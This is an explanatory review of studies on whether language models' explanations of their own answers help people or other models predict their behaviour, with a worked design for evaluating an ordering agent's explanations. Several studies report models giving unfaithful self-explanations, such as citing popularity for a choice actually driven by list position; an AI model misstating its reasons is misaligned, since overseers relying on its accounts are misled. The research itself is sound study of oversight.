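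GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. For an artificial model with a known formula, a vague but true description of the formula improved its score from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights improved it to 0.16. So the problem seems to have been the explanations. But the two models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their failure to explain themselves in 2023 is weak evidence about much more capable models.

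### Eighteen models explain their diagnoses

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the year's most positive result. The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A typical question gave nine facts about a patient, such as age, type of chest pain and cholesterol level, and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Other questions were about diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees who might quit, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

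For each question, the researchers found a similar case that differed in at most two facts, for a total of 7,000 pairs. Most of the similar cases came from real data, so the combinations of facts were realistic. Keeping the cases similar also reduced the problem with the chopsticks, because when the new case is very different, the predictor has to guess what else the model believes as well as apply the reasons it gave.

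Five language models acted as predictors. Mayne and colleagues scored explanations by the share of the possible improvement they delivered, which they call normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 points of error, so the gain is 33%. A score of 0 means no help, and a negative score means that the explanation made predictions worse.

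All 18 models had positive normalised scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Both figures matter because the normalised score depends heavily on the predictor's starting accuracy. A five-point improvement gives a score of 10% if the predictor starts at 50% accuracy, and 50% if it starts at 90%.

No explanation could have achieved 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. For two models, the researchers estimated the best possible score by sampling many answers to each question. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% against an estimated maximum of 77.8%, and gemma-3-27B-it scored 34.9% against 91.0%. Variation in the models' answers therefore accounts for less than half of each shortfall from 100%.

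Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved despite this stated preference.

Mayne and colleagues see their results as evidence of faithfulness. But an explanation can help without being faithful, so they also tried replacing each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations help only because they contain sensible remarks about heart disease, the replacements should help just as much.

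Replacement explanations from a model that knew nothing about the first model except its answer worked nearly as well, providing roughly 90% of the benefit. The models' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The advantage appeared in all five families, so it is probably real, and it suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. The replacements may have been partly accurate, since different models can weigh the same facts in similar ways. Even so, the small advantage is much better evidence of self-knowledge than the large overall gain.

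### Why did another study find no gain?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used an AI agent to search large collections of conversations for surprising responses and then investigate their causes by editing the prompts.

When Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code with a function called randomNum(max, min), it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led the model to treat "max" as an upper limit.

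The researchers turned such experiments into claims like "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Five language models of varying ability, acting as predictors, judged the claims first from the conversation alone and then with the studied model's explanation of its own behaviour as well.

Explanations from ordinary models did not help any of the five predictors. The researchers then trained two models on tens of thousands of the investigator's reports to explain their own behaviour in the same style. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Weak predictors still gained something from them, but strong predictors could already judge most claims well from the conversation,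 so they had more accuracy to lose.

They suggest their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A heart disease question lists nine facts, so an explanation that names the two or three most important ones narrows things down a lot, but a long conversation has hundreds of details that might matter.

Their choice of cases probably widened the gap. They looked for unexpected behaviour, where an obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong. Their false claims were also hypotheses that the investigator had considered promising enough to test, so a plausible but mistaken explanation could easily point to one of them. The two studies are therefore compatible, since models may explain routine judgements fairly well and their own odd mistakes badly. That would make their explanations less useful to people who want them mainly when something has gone wrong.

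Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong predictor access to three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved its judgements either. The tools often detected both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

Training worked much better when the models answered the yes-or-no claims about themselves directly. Both models improved substantially and became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than at least the smaller of the two. So the same investigations taught models to predict their own behaviour but not to explain it reliably. This resembles the split between describing and predicting in the board game study, though this case involved no human participants.

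### Step-by-step reasoning and highlighted sentences

The form of an explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared explanations that models wrote themselves with feature attributions. Like the saliency maps in the tank game, feature attributions pick out the most influential parts of the input.

Three models answered questions about short passages. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, then tried to predict each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage, using 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the change in its accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation.

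| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten to read smoothly | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

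A single word gives too little context to be useful. The fluent version did much worse than quoting the sentence, so explanations that are pleasant to read can be less informative.

Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped the predictor most, but much of the benefit depended little on which model wrote the reasoning. Reading Llama's reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy on the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own reasoning. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, a different model's explanation provided about 90% of the benefit.

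Some of the reasoning also came close to giving away the answer. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already included the fact that no such office appears in the passage. The predictor correctly switched from a made-up date to "no answer".

### One score, two uses

Researchers use the same gain in prediction accuracy to support two different conclusions: that the explanation is faithful, which is a claim about the language model, and that it improved a person's mental model, which is a claim about the person. Either conclusion can be true without the other.

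Karvonen and colleagues had a model pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Suppose you believe the explanation about popularity. As long as *Phineas and Ferb* stays at the top of the list, you will predict the model's choice correctly every time, and if you always use the same list, that may be all you need. But you will be wrong about why the model chooses it, and usually wrong about what it chooses once the order changes.

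A test of faithfulness should therefore include cases where the stated reason and other possible reasons lead to different predictions, such as a list with the famous show at the end. These cases can be rare or artificial. The predictor, which can reasonably be a language model, should also be as capable as possible, so that a failed prediction is more likely to be caused by a flaw in the explanation. Comparing the explanation with one from another model helps to separate information about this model from general good sense.

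To find out whether a person's mental model has improved, researchers need to test people like the intended users on questions like the ones they will face. It doesn't matter here if a much better reader could have extracted more from the explanation.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For cases with a single clear trigger, such as one phrase in the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether an explanation mentioned the trigger. Training made the models more likely to mention it, even though their explanations misled strong predictors overall. The researchers consider this result preliminary because the same AI pipeline produced both the training data and the answers used for marking. Still, an explanation can mention the right cause and be unhelpful because of everything else in it.

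### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Most of these studies used no human predictors, because people are slow and expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still trains a second model to make the predictions and uses its accuracy to approximate how useful the explanations would be to people. Whether this is reasonable depends on how closely the model's accuracy matches the explanations' usefulness to people.

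Some of the evidence looks good. On Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well (Cohen's kappa of 0.49) as people agreed with each other (0.50). Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for longer texts. For news summaries, agreement was 0.61 between GPT-4 Turbo and people and 0.54 among people. For medical suggestions, it was 0.65 between GPT-4 Turbo and people and 0.74 among people.

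But participants in the first study followed a rule for deciding what an explanation implied, and those in the second checked whether particular points appeared in a text. Neither group was freely predicting what a model would do. A language model can be good at these tasks without making the same intuitive guesses as a person who has just read an explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026) tested those guesses in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They had 28 people predict how a "robot", which was really GPT-4, would answer follow-up questions. People were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. That difference is roughly 15 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be luck. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

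The benefits looked far larger when language models were the predictors. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Part of this gain may have come from the models being more willing to answer. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question. Random guessing would get 50%, so the scoring probably counted it as wrong whenever it declined to guess. Where people and a model judged the same items, they gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

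Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models. For people, their evidence that explanations increase confidence is much stronger than their evidence that explanations increase accuracy. A study with only the two models would have given a very different impression.

People's written reasons suggest why they gained so little. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail turned a correct guess into a wrong one. For example, one participant read that being a mail carrier is less dangerous than some other jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

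*ALMANACS* also tested ten people, who each spent 40 hours making predictions on five of the topics. Overall, no explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. For hiring decisions, however, some explanations helped people but not GPT-4, which predicted better than they did on almost every task. The researchers reason that a predictor this good at learning from examples needs explanations less, so the benchmark is more likely to miss a benefit for people than to show one that doesn't exist.

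In Hong and Roth's study the error went the other way, with large benefits for the models and almost none for people. In the August study, whether an explanation helped or harmed depended on which model was predicting. So you can't assume that a language model's gain consistently understates or overstates a person's. The predictor may also ignore the explanation and rely on what it already knows, a risk that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* highlights in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations".

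Language models are still useful for screening explanations. If a capable model gets no benefit from an explanation, researchers might reasonably develop a better explanation before recruiting hundreds of people, though they will occasionally discard one that would have helped. But to claim that an explanation helps people, researchers need to test it with people on at least a sample of the same questions.

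### From one answer to a long task

Nearly all of these tests use a single answer, usually yes or no. Limpijankit and colleagues tested longer answers by breaking each explanation into separate points and checking how many of the expected points appeared in the model's next text. About 80% to 90% appeared in GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, but only 50% to 60% appeared in its medical suggestions. A model can follow the same general rule, such as including the main event, when summarizing many articles, but a small change in someone's symptoms may call for entirely different advice.

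A language-model agent adds a further difficulty, because it acts many times and each action affects what it sees next. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes the standard loop. At step t, the agent writes a thought rₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, such as the contents of a web page. It chooses the action from

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ, rₜ), where cₜ = (s, q, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

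Here s is the agent's standing instructions, q is the task, and the context cₜ contains everything that has happened so far. To predict step 30 from the beginning, you would have to foresee the 29 steps before it and everything the agent will find. In the washing machine example, you might understand the agent perfectly and still not know that the cheapest seller has run out of the part.

Errors also accumulate. If you have a 90% chance of predicting each step correctly, and the steps are independent, your chance of predicting 20 in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real steps aren't independent, however. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that agents make short-sighted choices early in a task, and that these choices grow in importance and are hard to undo. Missing one may make most of your later predictions wrong, while foreseeing it may make many later steps easy to predict.

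An explanation given at the start of a task may not contain the information you need, because the model may not have worked out the later steps, and it can't truthfully report what it hasn't settled. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to read upcoming reasoning steps from models' internal states. For the next two steps, the correct one was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Beyond that, the states were informative mainly for tasks with a regular pattern. The study tested steps of reasoning within one answer, not actions in the world.

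The test carries over better if the predictor sees the full record up to a particular step and predicts only the next action. Then errors don't accumulate, and the task is much like judging a claim about a conversation. Researchers could copy the record just before the agent buys the part, add "no returns" to the page, and ask the predictor whether the agent would still buy it. They could then check the prediction by running the agent several times from that point.

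None of these studies had people predict an agent's next action partway through a long task, with and without its explanation. The August study comes closest. About 9% of the prompts in its main collection came from conversations with tools or special instructions, and another collection consisted of simulated multi-turn scenarios. But it measured one response at a time rather than a long series of actions, and the predictors were language models.

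Average gains would be a poor guide for agents, because an agent's explanations can mislead at many points in a long task. Suppose an agent explains itself at 20 important decisions, and each explanation has a 7% chance of being badly misleading, about the rate Mayne and colleagues found for the stronger models. If the chances are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one explanation is badly misleading. The true rate for agents could be higher or lower, but even if explanations help on average, someone supervising an agent needs to know how often they fail at the decisions that matter.

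## What should be measured when prediction is not the goal?

If an explanation is meant to help people make decisions, researchers can measure those decisions directly. Asking people to predict the system's output is often cheaper, but researchers who do this tend to assume that explanations that do well on the prediction test will also work well in practice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked this assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by running both kinds of test with nearly the same explanations.

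### Predicting the AI's answer or making the decision

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food, each with a yes-or-no question about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the questions and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were of two kinds. "Inductive" explanations showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and people had to draw their own conclusions from them. "Deductive" explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, sometimes wrongly, as when it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

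In the proxy task, 183 people were told a plate's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw one kind for half of the questions and the other kind for the rest.

| | Inductive (similar plates) | Deductive (ingredients) |
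|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predictions correct | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: predictions correct when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Decision task: decisions correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: decisions correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people in the decision task | 37% | 63% |

The prediction scores gave no reason to choose one explanation over the other. But in the decision task, people followed the AI's wrong answers 52% of the time when they saw ingredients and 37% of the time when they saw similar plates (p = 0.01). They still preferred the ingredients and trusted the AI more when it listed them, whereas people in the proxy task had preferred and trusted the similar plates.

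The two evaluations agreed on some points. Overall accuracy in the decision task was also about the same for both explanations, and the differences in trust were small. The experiments also differed in more than the question people answered, since people saw the true fat content only in the proxy task. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so luck probably doesn't explain why the evaluations disagreed.

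The researchers think the difference comes from attention, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can make a decision without reading it. An explanation that takes effort may therefore do well in the proxy task and go unread in use. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. Eight out of 11 could easily be chance, but it gives some reason to think that a researcher's questions can change how people use an explanation.

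Accuracy with explanations should also be compared with baselines. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answer alone and 74% with its answer and an explanation. Accuracy was highest with explanations, but someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 75%.

This result shows that two explanations can have the same prediction score but differ in how well they help people catch errors. It comes from one task with two kinds of explanation, so it can't show that prediction scores are always a poor measure of how useful an explanation is.

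### The model's answer, the right answer and the model's mistakes

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (a different team from the one that asked GPT-4 about BLTs), separate three things that a person might know about a case x:

- f(x), the right answer
- g(x), the model's answer
- z(x), whether the model is wrong, which is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they match

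"Machine Explanations and Human Understanding" reviewed 32 studies and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned at least one of three things: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. A prediction task measures knowledge of the model's answer. A doctor choosing a treatment mainly needs to know the correct answer, while a developer looking for bugs mainly needs to know when the model is wrong. An auditor needs to know both the model's answers and its errors, to check whether they comply with the law.

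On a yes-or-no question, any two of these facts determine the third: the right answer, the AI's answer, and whether the AI is wrong. In the proxy task with the plates of food, people knew the right answer and had to work out the AI's. In the decision task, they knew the AI's answer and had to work out the right one. Both tasks therefore required people to judge whether the AI was wrong, yet they gave different results. So a test has to target the right kind of knowledge and also give people the same information, and the same freedom to ignore the explanation, as they would have in real use.

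Chen and colleagues also proved that an explanation derived only from the model can't help someone judge whether the model's answer is right if they know nothing about the subject and can already see the answer. Their example is an alien who can't read human languages and is sorting articles by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model labels articles containing that string of symbols "sports". It could then predict the model well on new articles, but it couldn't tell when "sports" was the wrong label. A person can tell because they know what basketball is.

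The proof assumes that the explanation contains no outside information about the model's accuracy. A note that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on a certain word would help even the alien, and the researchers recommend adding such information.

In one experiment, 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model's prediction and a highlight on either age or education. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced the names of these features with "A" and "B". This group agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who could see the names. This shows that people rely on a model more when they can't use their own knowledge. It doesn't show that their decisions are worse, because the study measured agreement, not accuracy.

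Researchers should therefore find out what participants already believe. Chen and colleagues expected people to think that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Only 70 of the 136 people who saw the feature names held both beliefs.

### Other questions to ask about an agent

An agent's actions also depend on one another and serve longer-term aims, so researchers can ask about these connections and aims too. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several measures using an imaginary game in which an agent controls a soldier who protects villagers from skeletons. The table draws on that comparison.

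| Question or measure | Explanation goal it fits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What will the soldier do next? | Anticipating or checking single actions | The move may be obvious, and one move out of hundreds reveals little about strategy |
| What is its overall goal? | Checking that the agent learned the intended objective | People may pick whichever goal sounds sensible, and the score depends on the options offered |
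| What is it trying to do over the next few moves? | Following or debugging a long task | Nobody has an agreed way to establish the true sub-goal, so the "right" answer may be the researcher's own guess |
| What change in the situation would make it act differently? | Influencing the agent, or finding out what an action depends on | Many changes may work, and finding the smallest one takes a lot of computation |
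| How well do the person and the agent do together? | Working with the agent | A skilled team may do well without using the explanation |

Gyevnar and Towers point out that a next-action test prevents researchers from including the next action in the explanation, since people could read off the answer. This rules out some useful explanations. In one of their examples, a soldier tells a human-controlled villager that it is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south. The villager can then move closer and keep farming safely. To use this message in a prediction test, researchers would have to delete the part about crossing the bridge, which is what the villager most needs to know.

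Other tests have the same problem. Asking people to name the agent's goal can't test an explanation that states the goal, and asking what would change the agent's action can't test an explanation that already says what would. If people will be able to read the answer in real use, researchers should let them read it in the study and measure what they do next. For the soldier's message, they could count how often the two players block each other or attempt the same job, and compare this with a group that plays with the same soldier but gets no message.

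Researchers can score the question about changing the situation more easily if they accept any change that works. Suppose someone says the soldier would attack the nearest skeleton if the villager were three tiles closer. The researchers can move the villager and run the agent to check. This is a good test for someone who wants to influence an agent, like the user who blocks off the stairs to make a robot take another route.

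Knowing an agent's overall goal doesn't tell you how well it pursues that goal, so someone choosing an agent to play for them would learn more from comparing agents' results. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people could also recognise one goal from a minus sign alone.

### Marking descriptions and finding faults

Some explanations are meant to help people give an accurate account of an agent, perhaps to a colleague or a regulator. The obvious test is to ask for that account, but it is hard to score. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) asked people to explain aloud what an agent had done and why. Raters identified relevant segments using a codebook, settled disagreements by discussion, and used the number of segments as a measure of depth of understanding. Like the concept score in the board game study, this count can be higher just because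 a person talked more.

Before reading any answers, researchers should list the facts about the agent that will earn credit. Each fact should be credited only once. They should deduct points for false statements, because otherwise people could score well by listing every idea they can think of. They should also report facts that people could read directly from the display separately from those they had to work out.

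The markers shouldn't know which explanation a person saw, and at least two of them should independently mark some of the same answers. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), two coders sorted 363 written explanations by style of reasoning, and both coded 72 of them, about a fifth. Researchers can use an overlap of this size to estimate how often markers agree. They should calculate agreement before the markers discuss their differences, because marks settled by discussion don't show how much the results depended on who did the marking. High agreement doesn't prove that the marking scheme rewards the right ideas, since two people can consistently apply a bad rule.

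Fault-finding avoids much of this difficulty if researchers plant the fault themselves, because they then know the right answer. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) showed people without AI expertise two agents that play Space Invaders and asked which one was flawed. But a random guess would be right half the time, and someone might pick the flawed agent only because it seemed to play worse. Asking people to describe the flaw makes the test more informative. Researchers should also include agents with no planted fault and count false alarms, since someone who calls every agent flawed will catch every planted fault.

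The review procedure can also affect the score, as After-Action Review did in Khanna and colleagues' study, so groups that see different explanations should follow the same procedure.

A person may notice a fault without knowing how to correct it. In *ACTER* (2024), people studied car crashes on a simulated highway, with explanations of how different actions could have prevented them. They then saw new crashes without explanations and had to name the earlier action to change. They were right 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.2% for people who had seen explanations that didn't suggest actions. If the goal is to help people repair an agent, the explanations clearly failed, even if people could describe the crashes well.

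*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a proposed repair without marking any text. A reviewer reads the record of an agent's failed task, picks one step and says what the agent should have done instead. The researchers reset the environment to just before that step, carry out the new action and let the agent continue on its own. They repeat this several times, and the score is the fraction of replays in which the agent completes the task. The prompts are written for language models, but people could take the same test.

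A successful replay doesn't prove that the reviewer found the cause, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Researchers should therefore also replay the task from the same step without the repair. If the agent succeeds in 30% of those replays and in 50% of the repaired ones, the repair raised the success rate by 20 percentage points.

### Feeling able to predict

Just as people can feel that they understand a system when they don't, they can feel able to predict one when they can't. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels. People rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. In paraphrase, the statements are:

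1. The system behaves predictably.
2. I can tell what it will probably answer.
3. I have seen enough of its answers to predict it.
4. I know from its past answers what it will probably say.
5. I can tell why it makes its decisions.
6. Its behaviour follows a consistent pattern.

The researchers started with 60 candidate statements. Six experts rated how clear and relevant they were, and 25 members of the public explained how they understood the statements that remained. Then 200 people used a shortlist of 12 to rate a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how random the system was.

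People's answers to the final six statements were highly consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.961 out of a maximum of 1, so high that some of the statements may be redundant. Scores also differed between versions of the system that should feel more or less predictable, and the version people saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. These results are good evidence that the questionnaire measures how predictable a system feels, but not that people who find it predictable can correctly predict what it will do.

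To find out, Schuff and colleagues tested another 200 people with a program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It made some odd mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted how the program would classify new sentences, and filled in the questionnaire.

| Compared with perceived predictability | Correlation |
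|---|---|
| A questionnaire on how transparent, understandable and predictable the system feels | 0.856 |
| Trust in the system | 0.558 |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | 0.248 |
| Correct predictions | 0.050 |

The last correlation isn't significantly different from zero. With 200 people, its margin of error runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, so a strong link is very unlikely. Schuff and colleagues report that the feeling predicts accuracy in a statistical model that adjusts for trust and several other factors, but you can't tell from a person's questionnaire score alone how well they will predict.

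How predictable the program felt and how accurately people predicted it also depended on different things. Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts of the same information did, but didn't clearly change accuracy. Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions much worse, but didn't clearly make it feel less predictable. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest drop in that feeling.

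The researchers suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews. If a sentence is obviously negative to you, you can easily feel that you know what the program will say. People have no such opinions about which class a blue triangle belongs to, and this may be why their feelings followed the design of the shape system more closely. The study didn't test this explanation, but it fits people's tendency to project their own judgement onto an AI.

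If the goal is to put a passenger at ease, whether the passenger feels able to predict the car is worth measuring for its own sake. A supervising driver who feels able to predict the car but can't may be in more danger than one who knows they can't, so for drivers researchers should measure both the feeling and the actual ability.

### A small evaluation for one goal

A study of professional fraud analysts is a good model for testing an explanation in use. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three analysts review real online purchases using a model's risk score. An earlier study with the same merchant had used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent, measured accuracy, and reported that explanations helped. The 2022 study used the real fraud rate of 15%, measured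 lost revenue, and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague.

Analysts lost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the risk score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with three standard kinds of explanation, a difference that wasn't significant. The explanations made them slower but more confident in their decisions. With random explanations they lost 9.0%, about the same as with real ones. The study had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so it can't settle whether explanations help in fraud detection. But it shows how much a conclusion can depend on the mix of cases and the score.

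Suppose the agent that orders a part for your washing machine has to show you each order and explain its choice before it pays. The explanation is meant to help you stop orders for the wrong part without stopping too many correct ones.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* shows how to turn such a goal into a test. The researcher specifies what might be true, what the person can do, and what each outcome is worth. Here the part is right or wrong, and the person can approve or reject the order. Suppose approving a wrong part costs $30 in postage and delay, approving a correct part costs nothing, and rejecting any order costs $5 of the person's time because they have to find the part themselves. If the chance of a wrong part is p, rejecting the order costs less on average when 30p > 5, or when p is above about 17%.

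Next, the researcher should check that an explanation could improve people's decisions. If 10% of orders are wrong, approving everything costs an average of $3 per order, while perfect decisions would cost $0.50, so better decisions could save up to $2.50 per order. But the researcher should first run a pilot without explanations, because if people already catch nearly every wrong part by comparing part numbers, even an excellent explanation will seem useless.

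The main study could have three groups of 40 people. One group sees only the orders, the second also sees the agent's explanations, and the third sees irrelevant notes of the same length, to check whether having something extra to read makes people more careful. Everyone judges 20 orders, two of which are wrong, and nobody learns this number in advance. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

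| | Wrong parts rejected | Correct parts rejected | Correct decisions | Average cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 0% | 0% | 90% | $3.00 |
| People without explanations | 40% | 5% | 89.5% | $2.23 |
| People with explanations | 70% | 10% | 88% | $1.70 |
| Perfect decisions | 100% | 0% | 100% | $0.50 |

The explanation slightly lowered the percentage of correct decisions, and approving everything would have scored higher than both groups. But the explanation saved about $0.53 per order, 30% of the most it could have saved, because missing a wrong part costs much more than rejecting a correct one. The researcher should therefore choose average cost as the main score before collecting any data, and also set the smallest saving that would justify the extra reading.

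The analysis should compare each person's average cost, not treat all 800 decisions in a group as independent. With 80 wrong orders per group, the study could detect a rise from 40% to 70% in the share that people reject, but could easily miss a rise of ten percentage points. Questions about people's reasons, or about what the agent would do next, should come after the last order so that they don't prompt anyone to study explanations they would otherwise have skipped.
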